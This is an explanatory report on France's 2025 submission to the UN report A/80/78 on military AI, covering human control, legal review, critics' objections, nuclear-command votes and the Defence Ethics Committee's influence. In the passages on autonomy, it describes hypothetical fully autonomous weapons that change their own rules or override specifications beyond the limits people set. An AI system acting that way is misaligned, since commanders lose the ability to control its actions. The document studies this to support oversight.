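# France's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on AI in the military domain (A/80/78)

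## What did the UN ask for, and what did France send?

In April 2025 France sent the United Nations its views on artificial intelligence (AI) in the military domain. The UN had asked all its member states for their views, and in June it published 31 of their replies, including France's, in a report to the General Assembly numbered A/80/78. It asked about military AI in general, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, although states dispute the exact definition. States already discuss LAWS in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms.

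France's reply exists in two versions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) posted the full submission, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*, on its website in French. A version about a fifth as long appears in Annex I of A/80/78.

### What counts as military AI

There is no universally agreed definition of AI. UNODA's overview page, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, uses a broad one that covers systems people design and train to learn, solve problems, make predictions and perform other tasks that call for something like human intelligence. France's submission first defines AI as a discipline, founded notably on mathematics, that aims to simulate human mental faculties with machines. It then lists areas where armed forces can use AI: decision support in planning and conducting operations, collaborative combat, cyber defence and influence, logistics and maintenance,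 intelligence, robotics, administration and health.

Decision support can come very close to the use of force. The software gathers and sorts information and may propose a course of action, and a commander then decides. With LAWS, the machine itself picks the target. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a commander with minutes to act may have little to go on except what the software shows.

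Both fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. France's text relies on three IHL principles. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including when they choose weapons.

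### Resolution 79/239 and the report that followed

The UN General Assembly requested the report in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), which is its resolution 79/239. In paragraph 7, it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses for international peace and security, summarise them in a report that also catalogued existing and emerging proposals for norms, and attach the views themselves. The report was meant "for further discussion by States", and the Assembly did not ask for a treaty or set up a negotiating body.

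The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to its voting record. UNODA notes that it was the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain.

France had helped write the request it was answering. The UN General Assembly's record of the draft resolution lists 22 states as authors, including France. The preamble already outlined an answer. It mentioned compliance with IHL and the protection of civilians as benefits, and an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, proliferation to non-state actors and biased data as risks. Much of France's own list also appears there, so its headings are best read as common ground among the sponsors. France's particular contribution is mostly in its examples and the conditions it attached.

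UNODA sent out its call for submissions on 12 February 2025, with a deadline of 11 April. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote a briefing note to help states prepare. France's reply is dated 11 April.

The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025), the resulting report, is 151 pages long in English. It was the Secretary-General's first on military AI, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Sections II to VI summarise states' submissions, "without prejudice to their individual positions". Section VII gives the Secretary-General's observations and conclusions. Annex I reproduces the replies of the 31 states and the European Union. It contains no reply from the United States, which co-authored the draft resolution. Annex II reproduces replies from international organisations, the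 Red Cross, civil society, researchers and one company, Microsoft.

France's position appears under its own name only in Annex I. The summary attributes points to "several States" or to no one. For example, it lists excessive energy consumption as a technical risk without mentioning that France raised the point.

### The opportunities France lists

The full submission has three parts. Part I weighs opportunities against risks. Part II proposes principles and measures for "responsible AI" throughout a system's life, including human control and legal review (a state's check that a new weapon is lawful). Part III is about the international process France would like to see.

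Part I begins with planning. France expects AI to work through data that sensors have gathered over a long period and give commanders a faster and more reliable picture of where the enemy is, how the ground lies and whether civilians are present. The French forces are working to bring AI into their planning and want to use their records of incidents with munitions and explosives to predict threats in a given area.

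Two examples concern military personnel. Pilot training is long, demanding and expensive, and a system named "IA FPN" analyses data from flights and simulators so that instructors can see early which students are struggling and with what. The other system, Oreille d'or ("golden ear"), is named after the navy's specialist sonar listeners. It sifts large amounts of acoustic data and picks out the few signals that need a specialist's attention. The specialist still does the skilled work but no longer has to spend hours listening to the rest.

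AI can also help defend computer networks, for example by automatically searching for security flaws, and can detect forged passages in video, images or audio. A translation system called "Resistance" should let soldiers talk to local people and authorities without a network connection. France lists the system under peacekeeping, reasoning that forces that can talk to the population are better placed to counter disinformation.

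France's largest claim is that AI could strengthen respect for IHL. Processing data on a massive scale could make it easier to distinguish combatants from non-combatants. Better analysis could improve collateral damage estimation, the method planners use to estimate civilian losses before a strike, and so improve judgements of proportionality. A wider choice of weapons and means, some of them non-lethal, would help with precaution. The argument depends on the system's information being accurate, a premise France does not defend at this point. If the system is wrong about who is a combatant, the same speed and volume of processing will spread the error. France gives no figures and names no French system that has improved any of these judgements.

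A more concrete example is demining, where the French army is working with companies on drones that carry cameras, infrared sensors and ground-penetrating radar. AI combines the readings and shows the probability that a mine is present. Other humanitarian uses on the list include damage assessment from satellite images, forecasts of population movements, and robots that search for survivors.

France discusses arms control at length. It says AI could search satellite images and radar data for mobile missiles, secret launches or changes at weapons factories. AI could also help inspectors choose which sites to visit and anticipate unknown routes for making chemical weapons, so that states can identify them and prevent their development. Using AI to analyze customs records and trade data might reveal illegal arms deliveries. France adds that AI could reduce accidental escalation by catching errors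 in the classification of threats before they cause a false alarm.

Much of this is in the conditional or future tense. Of the named French systems, the forces "are developing" Oreille d'or and are putting forward IA FPN and Resistance. None of the three selects targets. Critics are most troubled by software that helps decide whom to strike, and in Part I France addresses such uses only by expressing a general hope for better compliance with the law.

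### The risks

France divides the risks into those that come with the technology and those that affect international security. The first group starts with bias. Training data may be unrepresentative, for example in the ethnic make-up of a population, or an adversary may tamper with the data or the model so that it produces an abnormal result, possibly on command. France also lists under bias the risk that an outsider may be able to reconstruct sensitive training data from the finished system, although this is more a leak than a bias and has different remedies. Some systems also give results that nobody can readily explain, which makes them hard to trust in critical roles.

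France also lists energy, a less expected concern. It blames the race to build ever more powerful generative models for exponential growth in the consumption of resources, including cooling water, and questions whether this approach is sustainable. For an army, the concern is partly practical, because a unit without a connection can make little use of a system that needs a data centre.

On international security, France warns that a breakthrough in detection, attack or decision-making could upset the balance between states and favour escalation, because attacks would become faster, larger and better coordinated. Competition for military superiority could turn into an arms race, which would be hard to contain because so much of the technology is also civilian. Countries with modest conventional forces could fight or destabilise others more easily. Non-state groups could do something similar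 with off-the-shelf products. They would not need to lead the field, since mastering a few key technologies may be enough to achieve a tactical surprise. France also lists influence operations, rapid cyberattacks and attempts to paralyse an opponent's command as risks.

The last risk is a loss of accountability, because people who depend on a machine may stop seeing its results as their responsibility. France concludes that human responsibility must be guaranteed.

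France introduces the security risks with the phrase "in the wrong hands". The phrase fits terrorists and hostile states, but it fits escalation less well, because two careful armed forces with fast systems could still misread each other. France also doesn't say whether it expects AI to do more to prevent false alarms or to speed up crises. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons, which is notable because France is a nuclear power, and the submission doesn't explain the omission. According to the United Nations summary, several other states stressed human control over nuclear weapons. Germany, whose reply is printed directly after France's, warns about AI in nuclear command systems.

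### The full submission and the annexed version

States had notice that the UN might not print their submissions in full. In the version of its 12 February call sent to international organisations, UNODA (2025) asked for short texts and warned that "executive summaries may be requested" for the report, with the full views going on its website. UNODA used the same sentence that year in a note to member states about another resolution. It set no limit in the call for a single submission, but capped the whole annex of organisations' views at 30,000 words.

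On 24 April, thirteen days after the deadline, UNODA (2025) sent member states tighter word limits because the UN was short of cash. The limit for the annex of states' views was 45,000 words, which may also have had to cover the report itself. Divided among 32 replies, that allowed an average of at most about 1,400 words each. France's annexed text has about 1,100 words in English. The limits could easily explain its length, but neither UNODA's notes nor the report identifies who shortened it. The French edition of the UN report marks the text as a French original, and many of the annexed text's sentences are shortened copies of sentences in the full submission.

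| | Full submission | Annexed version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 5,000 words, in French | About 1,100 words in English |
| Definition of AI and list of military uses | Opens the text | Absent |
| Deepfake detection | One system, as an example | Forces "rely on" such systems |
| REAIM | A basis for future principles | Absent |
| Paris Declaration | Cited in support of human control | Absent |
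| Limits on research | Opposes overly broad bans and warns against excessive rule-making | Opposes overly broad bans only |
| New UN process on military AI | Must wait until the GGE's current mandate ends in 2026 | No condition on timing |

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of international summits that began in The Hague in 2023. The Paris Declaration, on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems, came out of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The report's format allowed references to both, since the replies of Germany and Greece in the same annex mention them.

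The annexed version leaves out a condition on timing, and this omission changes the meaning most. In that version, France favours a dedicated process on military AI and suggests that a committee of the General Assembly could host it. France also wants the GGE to continue after 2026. A diplomat who read only the annexed version could reasonably suppose that France was ready to begin the dedicated process at once.

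The shorter, annexed version of France's submission makes a stronger claim about deepfakes than the full version. The full version gives the example of a system that detects deepfakes and false information aimed at the armed forces, but the example is a fragment without a verb and does not say whether anyone was using the system. The annexed version states, in both French and English, that the forces already rely on such systems.

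The English translation also changes some of the meaning. The pilot-training system is being put forward in the French text but "has been established" in the English. The French edition of the United Nations report recommends suitable defences ("défenses adaptées") against attacks on data, but the English has "appropriate bans", apparently because the translator read "défense" in its other sense of "prohibition". France calls human responsibility "indérogeable", meaning it allows no exceptions, but the translation uses "inalienable", which means it cannot be given away.

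## What does France say about human responsibility and control?

Part II of France's full submission addresses the loss of accountability by following a system from design to combat. Human responsibility means that identifiable people answer for the system's design, deployment and use. Human control means that people can direct, check, override or stop it. France treats responsibility as fixed but lets the degree of control vary, and most objections to its position arise from combining the two.

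### Checks on the system

France first says that AI that armed forces design and use to injure, kill, damage or neutralise, directly or indirectly, comes under the same rules as any other means of warfare. One of those rules, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal review can stop a purchase or result in approval with restrictions on use.

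Unlike a shell, software that learns from data may behave differently after its review, so France wants reviewers to adapt their methods. They need technical skills, must be able to assess algorithms that change, and should re-evaluate a system after forces have used it in the field. They must also conduct a new review when innovations or new components could significantly change a system's effects. France considers repeated review especially relevant for AI that helps to identify, select or engage targets. This matters for decision support, since a government could argue that software that only makes recommendations is not a weapon and needs no review. France doesn't explicitly reject that argument, but a tool that identifies targets fits France's description of such AI.

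France does not say who decides whether a change is significant. A new warhead is obviously a significant change, but a retrained model can look identical to its users and still behave differently in one kind of neighbourhood.

France wants a risk analysis at the design stage of every system, to find the functions where an error could do the most harm and set stricter requirements for them. Each system also needs defined use cases, which are the tasks it has been tested and validated for, and in some cases certified for. Testers should repeat their checks as the system and its uses change, and study how people work with it in real operating conditions, including degraded ones.

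An enemy or an accident may contaminate or expose a system's data, or cut off access to it. France recommends watermarks, encryption and special training for the models. It also wants the data to be "sovereign" but doesn't explain what that requires.

France says that once a system is in service, operators should report its errors, noting the context and the type of mistake, so that engineers can retrain it on real, labelled data. France calls this ability crucial. Each retraining may produce a system that lawyers have not reviewed, and France repeats here that legal review has to be iterative.

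France states most of these requirements without saying who must meet them, so it is unclear whether the ministry, the manufacturer or the unit in the field is responsible for a given test.

### Fixed responsibility, variable control

When force is used, France says, the operator or commander must be able to exercise "discernement" (judgement) and check that a proposed result is correct and consistent with orders. The law also requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants, collect all up-to-date information, ask for legal advice and do what is practically possible to limit harm to protected people and property. France concludes that human control is indispensable because someone has to read the system's output critically and be able to set it aside.

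France allows no exceptions to human responsibility, and commanders remain responsible however much work they hand to a machine. Operators and commanders may have to answer for serious violations of the law of armed conflict, so France says armed forces should formalise who is responsible for command, control and execution, whatever functions an AI system performs. France also wants clear responsibilities for those who develop, program, buy and deploy the system.

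France says human control should be "appropriate and evolving". The right amount depends on the people (their fatigue, stress and skill), the technology (how transparent it is and whether it helps users validate results) and how fast and complicated the situation is. The intensity of a conflict also affects how much the command delegates. Where appropriate, systems should let commanders and their delegates raise or lower the autonomy of some functions. France warns against control so tight that it hampers the system and its benefits are lost.

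There is a good case for flexibility. A rule that two officers must approve every output would be far too strict for software that sorts sonar recordings and perhaps too weak for software that proposes air strikes. A crew defending a ship against missiles also can't follow the same procedure as a planning staff that has a week to decide.

The natural reading of France's submission is that more intense combat justifies more delegation, because there is less time for each decision, though France doesn't say so outright. But heavy fighting also makes people more tired and stressed, and so more likely to miss a mistake. France lists both considerations and doesn't say what to do when they conflict. Because commanders remain responsible even as their control loosens, they could end up answering for results they had little chance to influence.

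The submission's only explicit minimum for human control is a pledge from the Paris Declaration not to leave life-and-death decisions to an autonomous weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This pledge gives little guidance on decision-support systems, because a person always gives the final approval when they are used.

France relies on training to make human control effective. Before a system is used in operations, operators, commanders and their advisers should learn its strengths and limits. They should be able to notice when it is degraded, contaminated or not good enough, and take over ("reprendre la main").

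The annexed version omits much of this. It contains the fixed principle and a sentence about human, technical and contextual factors, but does not link delegation to the intensity of combat. It also leaves out the commander's ability to set an output aside and the aim of teaching people to take over.

### An illustration, from design to strike

This example is invented, and France does not describe such a system. Suppose an army orders software that analyzes drone footage and radio signals, proposes buildings to strike, and estimates how many civilians each strike would kill.

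The developers' risk analysis should single out the civilian estimate, because an estimate that is too low can make an unlawful attack look lawful. That is more serious than a mistake in sorting footage, which wastes an analyst's time. The developers therefore test the estimate most rigorously, using footage of farms and villages in daylight, and this becomes the defined use case. The state's lawyers do the legal review and approve the tool on condition that nobody uses it in cities.

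In the first month, operators notice that the model misses people sheltering in cellars. They report each case with the time of day and the type of building. Engineers label the new footage and retrain the model. The new version will give different estimates and could change which strikes go ahead, so the lawyers should review it again before any unit receives it.

One evening the tool proposes a farmhouse as an enemy command post and estimates no civilian deaths. The commander checks the proposal against her orders and asks when the drone filmed the house. The footage is six hours old. She sends another drone, which films a family unloading a car. After talking to her legal adviser, she sets the estimate aside and calls off the strike. If she had approved the strike based on the old footage, she might have had to answer for the deaths. Investigators would also want to know who had tested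 the tool, who had cleared it, and who had let a unit use it at dusk even though it had been tested only in daylight.

Now suppose the enemy attacks along the whole front and the tool proposes 40 buildings an hour, which gives a single commander 90 seconds for each. She can delegate approvals to junior officers or let the software discard the lowest-scoring proposals, and France's text forbids neither. Her legal duties are the same as before, but she no longer has time to send a second drone.

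### The critics' case

Several organisations that replied to the same UN call doubt whether a signature under such conditions amounts to control. In Annex II of the UN report, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, which it considers particularly strong under pressure. It warns that someone could launch an attack solely on the basis of the output and become a "human rubber stamp". It also worries that the data behind a system can lose their value soon after fighting starts, because each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other. Even so, the ICRC accepts that careful use of such tools could reduce the risk to civilians, provided that people still make the legal decisions.

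AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark, argues in the same annex that people may over-trust a system even when they know it can go wrong. It also argues that tools that recommend an action narrow the options a commander considers. If the human role shrinks to "box-checking", AutoNorms considers the result comparable to an autonomous system. France relies heavily on teaching people about a system's limits, but on the AutoNorms account, an officer with that training can still approve too many of its recommendations.

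The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts founded in 2009, takes the strongest position. ICRAC (2025) argues that generating targets faster and in greater numbers makes human judgement "impossible or, de facto, meaningless". It also objects to how developers classify people. Training data may label someone an "operative" or "affiliate" of an armed group, but ICRAC considers these categories vague and says the boundaries of the target group are often poorly defined. The system then looks for people who resemble those already in the category, which ICRAC calls guilt by association. ICRAC concludes that armed forces must not use AI targeting if it proves contrary to international law.

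None of the three submissions contains figures on how often officers approve bad recommendations. ICRAC's claim is also too strong as a general rule, because a staff with a week to plan can check even a very fast tool's proposals. But states told the UN that speed is a main advantage of military AI, and an army that buys a tool for its speed will be reluctant to take a week to plan.

France partly addresses this. It recognises dependence on technology as a risk, wants studies of how people use the tools in practice, and insists that users must be able to reject an output. Error reports and retraining should help when data go stale, though only after the first errors. France offers less on ICRAC's point about categories. Its data measures deal with contaminated, missing and stolen data, and it warns about unrepresentative data. But a clean dataset can still label an armed group's cook as a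 fighter if its designers defined the category that way. A legal review might catch this, but France doesn't list the definition of a target as something to review.

The submission also sets no measurable standards for human control. France gives no minimum time for a decision, no cap on the number of targets one person may approve and no acceptable error rate. It does not require anyone to record why they approved a strike. It does not explain how to divide responsibility between a commander who trusted a certified tool and the people who certified it. These omissions are not evidence that French forces lack such limits, because an army is very unlikely to publish its targeting rules in a paper for the UN. But other governments cannot tell from the submission the minimum human control France would accept.

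### Germany's framework and the split among states

Germany, by contrast, treats an effective "framework of human control" as necessary for weapons systems to comply with IHL. Its reply to the UN defines this framework as technically possible steps that set clear boundaries within which the algorithm may operate. Germany adds that control also involves judgement, and that context matters a great deal on the battlefield.

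France would agree about context, but the two countries differ on when people exercise most of their control. In Germany's concept, people exercise much of it in advance by setting boundaries, which are harder to weaken under pressure during an operation. France's defined use cases are similar, but France puts them under reliability, and its passage on variable control is mainly about adjustments during operations. In the example above, Germany would probably count the ban on using the tool in cities as part of human control. However, Germany's reply is no more precise than France's about where the boundaries should lie. It also discusses the framework in connection with weapons systems, so applying it to decision support is a matter of interpretation.

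Paragraph 34 of the United Nations report shows that states disagree about human control. Many stressed the need for human control and responsibility at all times, and the summary mentions "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as important concepts. Other states considered these concepts insufficiently defined. One view was that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict military AI. France refers to "appropriate" control but never uses the term "meaningful" control. It insists on the principle of human control, but its warning about hampered systems shows that it shares some of the concern about restrictions.

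The summary records no such disagreement over responsibility, which the Secretary-General ranks among the main challenges of military AI. France's position is therefore firm on responsibility, where states largely agree, and more flexible on control, which they dispute. This may help in a negotiation, but it postpones the harder argument about how much control is enough.

### Nuclear command

France has a separate policy on human control of nuclear weapons, where a sliding scale would be alarming, but it left that policy out of the submission. France and the United Kingdom say they have long had a policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The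 Franco-British wording also covers steps before the decision, such as the warnings and analysis that a president would receive. It allows AI in those steps as long as people stay involved, and it doesn't define "critical".

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that corrupted data in a command system could lead to a hasty or misguided launch. In June 2025 the Secretary-General urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. Mexico then proposed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, which became resolution 80/23, *Risques liés à l’intégration de l’intelligence artificielle dans les systèmes de commandement* (United Nations, 2025). The Assembly demanded continued human control and oversight of nuclear command, control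 and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not decide on nuclear use autonomously. The resolution's preamble took note of the Franco-British declaration.

France voted against the resolution, which the General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The other opponents included the United Kingdom, the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Germany, China, India and Pakistan had abstained in committee. No nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026).

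France delivered its *Explanation of vote* (2025) in committee on 31 October for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. It gave the official reason for the vote in one sentence, objecting that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The text did mention benefits, but only for disarmament, such as better verification. France may have been thinking of AI that catches false alarms, which it had listed among the opportunities in April, though it didn't say so. In the same statement, the three governments repeated their commitment to human control.

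The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that the committee voted separately on two paragraphs and that France opposed both. One was a warning that malfunctions, intrusions and biases could produce misleading outputs and lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. France had described similar weaknesses of AI in its own submission six months earlier. The other paragraph only placed the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session. France's vote against it suggests that France objected to the Assembly taking up the matter at all, and not just to the balance of the text. The committee did not vote separately on the demand for human control, so the record does not show whether France would have accepted that demand by itself.

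At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. France and the other eight nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

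## How does the submission draw on France's Defence Ethics Committee?

France had worked out most of its position on responsibility and control before the UN called for submissions in February 2025. Much of Part II of the full submission comes, often word for word, from the Defence Ethics Committee's January 2025 *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies by the French armed forces*. France names the Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense, or COMEDEF) in the submission and says it made France the first major military power with a permanent body on the ethics of new defence technology. But France does not cite the opinion, so UN readers could not tell which advice the government had copied, softened or left out.

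### An advisory body chosen by the minister

The armed forces minister established the Committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it that day for advice on autonomous weapons. The Committee responded with its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021). It advises political and military authorities on ethical questions raised by new technology and by changes in warfare and in the military profession. It has also written about augmented soldiers, the digital equipment soldiers carry, ethics training, space defence and the role of civilians in defence. Its opinions are not binding. When the 2021 opinion came out, ActuIA reported that the ministry would study it before the minister commented.

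The minister appoints all 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once. Bernard Pêcheur, a retired section president at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has chaired the committee from the start. He still held the post in December 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025). The vice-chair is a former army chief of staff. The Comité d'éthique de la défense's list of members from 2025 shows that six others held posts in the armed forces or in the DGA, the ministry's procurement agency, including a fighter pilot in command of the national air operations centre. The list also includes academics in history, management and geography, a neurologist, a specialist in information processing at the national aerospace research centre, and the former president of a banking confederation.

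In Geneva, France has called the Committee "independent". One of its members wrote in War on the Rocks in 2021 that it "reports directly to the country's defense minister". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the minister chooses the members and sets the question, and they may then reason as they like. However, a minister who disliked an opinion could decline to reappoint the members who wrote it. None of the members' biographies mentions work for a humanitarian organisation, so the Committee had no obvious advocate for the kind of objection that the Red Cross raised at the UN.

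Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), deputies from the left-wing party La France insoumise, go further in *Amendement N° AE1*. They accept that the 2025 opinion is not the government's official position, but say that the Committee draws up its opinions in consultation with the government. They don't describe the consultation. Having officers on the Committee does help, because they know how people behave in a headquarters under pressure, and some of the opinion's best passages are about that. But agreement between the ministry and a committee it appoints is weak evidence that their shared position would survive outside criticism.

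### Fully and partially autonomous weapons

The Committee's 2021 opinion introduced a distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons that France has used in negotiations ever since. The Committee defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own rules of operation, particularly for engaging targets, beyond the limits people set for it. Such a weapon can also act without a human command assessing the situation. A partially autonomous weapon carries out tasks within limits of time and space, and commanders assign those tasks after assessing the situation. It also needs technical safeguards so that commanders can't stop assessing the situation and reporting on it.

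The tasks may include identifying and attacking a target. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy rocket launchers in one valley during the next hour. If the drone finds a launcher and fires, it is partially autonomous under the Committee's definition, because the commander set the targets, area and time. If it could add lorries to its targets or move on to the next valley without the commander's approval, it would be fully autonomous.

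The Defence Ethics Committee wanted France to refuse to use, make or export fully autonomous weapons. It argued that these weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its armed forces, give no assurance of compliance with IHL and violate military ethics. It accepted partially autonomous weapons under conditions set out in 25 guidelines. For example, only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress, and one weapon may not give another a mission outside the original limits without the chain of command's approval.

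A weakness of the prohibition is that it covers little. A French parliamentary report of 2020 defined lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The drone in the valley already meets that definition. The Committee, however, reserved the term LAWS for fully autonomous weapons, which official French definitions described as not yet existing. It noted that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a human must have programmed it to do so. France therefore gives up little at present by renouncing fully autonomous weapons.

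The Committee also admitted that the distinction could be hard to maintain. In exceptional cases, commanders might accept a weapon overriding its specifications because doing so could bring an operational advantage. The Committee concluded that the distinction had to rest on technical and organisational safeguards as well as good intentions.

France soon presented the distinction in Geneva. *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), a French working paper for the GGE, proposed that states renounce fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. That time, France explicitly credited the Committee and said that its national guidance built on the Committee's opinion.

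France's *Resolution 78/241 « Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems »* (2024), its reply to an earlier UN request for views, develops this into a "two-tier approach" and proposes a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The first tier would ban weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", as well as autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that nobody can limit, anticipate and control. The second tier would permit other lethal autonomous weapons systems, subject to legal reviews, risk assessments, training and sufficient human control.

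The Committee applied the term LAWS only to fully autonomous systems. The annex to the 2024 submission, which France wrote with six other European states, applies it to all systems that can identify, select, track and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, whether fully or partially autonomous. This difference can mislead anyone who reads the texts together. The broader usage brought France closer to the common definition but did not change what it would ban or allow.

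The Paris Declaration's pledge repeats the wording of the ban, so the only explicit minimum in France's 2025 submission was a ban that France already supported. The Committee had deliberately left decision support out of its 2021 opinion, so France needed another source for that topic.

### The opinion of January 2025

The Committee returned to the subject when the minister asked it for an opinion on AI in defence. It interviewed civilian and military figures, visited units and produced nine principles and twelve guidelines. The first four principles concern the lawful use of force, and one of them says that AI is subject to the same law as everything else the forces use. The other five deal with research, military medicine, defined use cases, how human decisions depend on context, and the level of command that should make them. The guidelines are more practical and cover legal review, testing,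 data, training, responsibility and feedback from operators.

France borrowed from the opinion well beyond Part II. The submission opens with the Committee's definition of AI, word for word. The passages on IA FPN, Oreille d'or and Resistance follow the Committee's list of possible uses, but leave out that the ministry's AI agency had presented all three at Eurosatory 2024, a defence trade show. The deepfake detector was also shown there. The Committee introduced each item on its list with a fragment that began "for example", which probably explains why the submission's sentence about the detector has no verb. A trade-show demonstration does little to support the stronger claim in the annexed version.

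The argument that AI could strengthen respect for IHL appeared in a 2019 report by the ministry's own AI task force. The Defence Ethics Committee took it from that report and repeated it without adding evidence. France then presented much the same argument to the UN, although nobody had tested it.

France copied only part of the Committee's list of possible uses. The Committee included "targeting support, or even targeting" and "combat decision support, or even combat decision-making". It also described DeMAIA, a system that monitors images from an armoured vehicle's six cameras and draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. The submission does not mention DeMAIA, and its list of military uses has no entry for targeting. It presents better estimates of collateral damage, the Committee's example of targeting support, only as a benefit for civilians.

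### The same passages, side by side

The borrowing is clearest in the French originals. The table compares the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* with the full submission.

| Subject | Committee, January 2025 | France, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility (§65, guideline 9) | "Un principe indérogeable", with formal chains of responsibility for command, control and execution | Same phrase, same chains |
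| Variable control (§52, guideline 6) | Control should be "nécessaire et suffisant"; commanders can vary the level of "automatisation" | Control should be "approprié"; commanders can vary the level of "autonomie" |
| Defined use cases (principle 7) | Each system needs defined uses for which it has passed tests, and the checks need periodic revision | Same two sentences, with "IA" for "intelligence artificielle" |
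| Error reporting and retraining (§70–71) | Record errors; retrain on real data labelled "selon leur conformité ou non à nos valeurs" | Same, without the words about values |
| Open research (§33) | No "interdits" (prohibitions) laid down in advance | No "interdictions trop larges" (overly broad prohibitions) laid down in advance |

The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) already called human responsibility "un principe indérogeable", but only for decision-making autonomy in lethal weapons. In 2025 the Committee extended the principle to all military AI, and France adopted this wider version. The Committee's English translation described the principle as one that "must not be breached" in 2021 and as "inalienable" in 2025, the word used in the UN report.

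The Committee justified the principle by appealing to the highest values of civilisation and to the French constitutional order. France's submission instead cites commanders' legal liability, which suits an international audience better because the French constitution does not apply to other states.

The change from "necessary and sufficient" to "appropriate" control matters more. "Necessary" control implies a minimum that somebody has to define and that a system can fail to meet. "Appropriate" is easier for other governments to accept and harder to violate. France may have chosen the word only because diplomats already used it, but it still sets a looser standard. The Committee's wording was more demanding, although the Committee did not define the minimum either.

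In its passage on retraining, the submission asks only for labelled data, whereas the Committee wanted people to label data according to whether it complied with French values. The omission weakens the passage, because the Committee's test would at least have made engineers ask what a correct result is. "Our values" would have been an odd test to propose to 193 states, but France could have replaced it with compliance with international humanitarian law.

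The submission is more moderate on research than the Committee's opinion. The Committee opposed any prohibitions on the purpose and scope of research programmes, so that France could study what an enemy might use even if ethical reasons barred its own forces from using it. France kept this argument but objected only to overly broad bans, which leaves room for narrow ones and fits better with its support for banning one class of weapon.

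France's submission turns a specific concern of the Committee's into a general warning against excessive rule-making that could hold back research. The Committee had warned that civilian rules could spread to AI programmes for personnel, finance and logistics and slow down operations. It had also complained about the 257-page length of the European Union's AI Act, even though the Act exempts military systems.

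### Advice that France left out

The submission omits some of the Defence Ethics Committee's clearest statements, including that "responsibility cannot be attributed to an artificial intelligence system". France's position implies this, so the omission changes little in substance, although the sentence would have been easy for other states to endorse.

The Committee is also franker about intense combat than France, which only says that the intensity of a conflict influences delegation. The Committee wants forces to be able to automate some tasks when an enemy uses automated systems or attacks with more weapons than people can handle one by one, so that they can respond quickly enough and on a large enough scale. It also says that when a commander is mentally overloaded, the tool should be robust enough to propose reliable "instinctive solutions". This answers the conflict between speed and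 fatigue that France left open, but uncomfortably, because it relies most on the machine when the commander is least able to check it.

Saintoul and colleagues object to this flexibility. Citing Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, they argue that the opinion seems to compromise France's earlier refusal to ever accept full autonomy in weapons, because the Committee did not explicitly rule it out. In July 2026, the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee adopted their amendment, which added a reference to the opinion to a draft resolution on autonomous weapons. Their objection goes too far, because the Committee presented its 2025 opinion as a sequel to the one from 2021, wrote of automating "certain tasks", and reserved the decision to accept or refuse a risk for humans. But the deputies are right that the Committee set no upper limit on automation,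 and phrases such as "or even targeting" give grounds for their concern. France's submission is firmer on this point because it repeats the pledge from the Paris Declaration.

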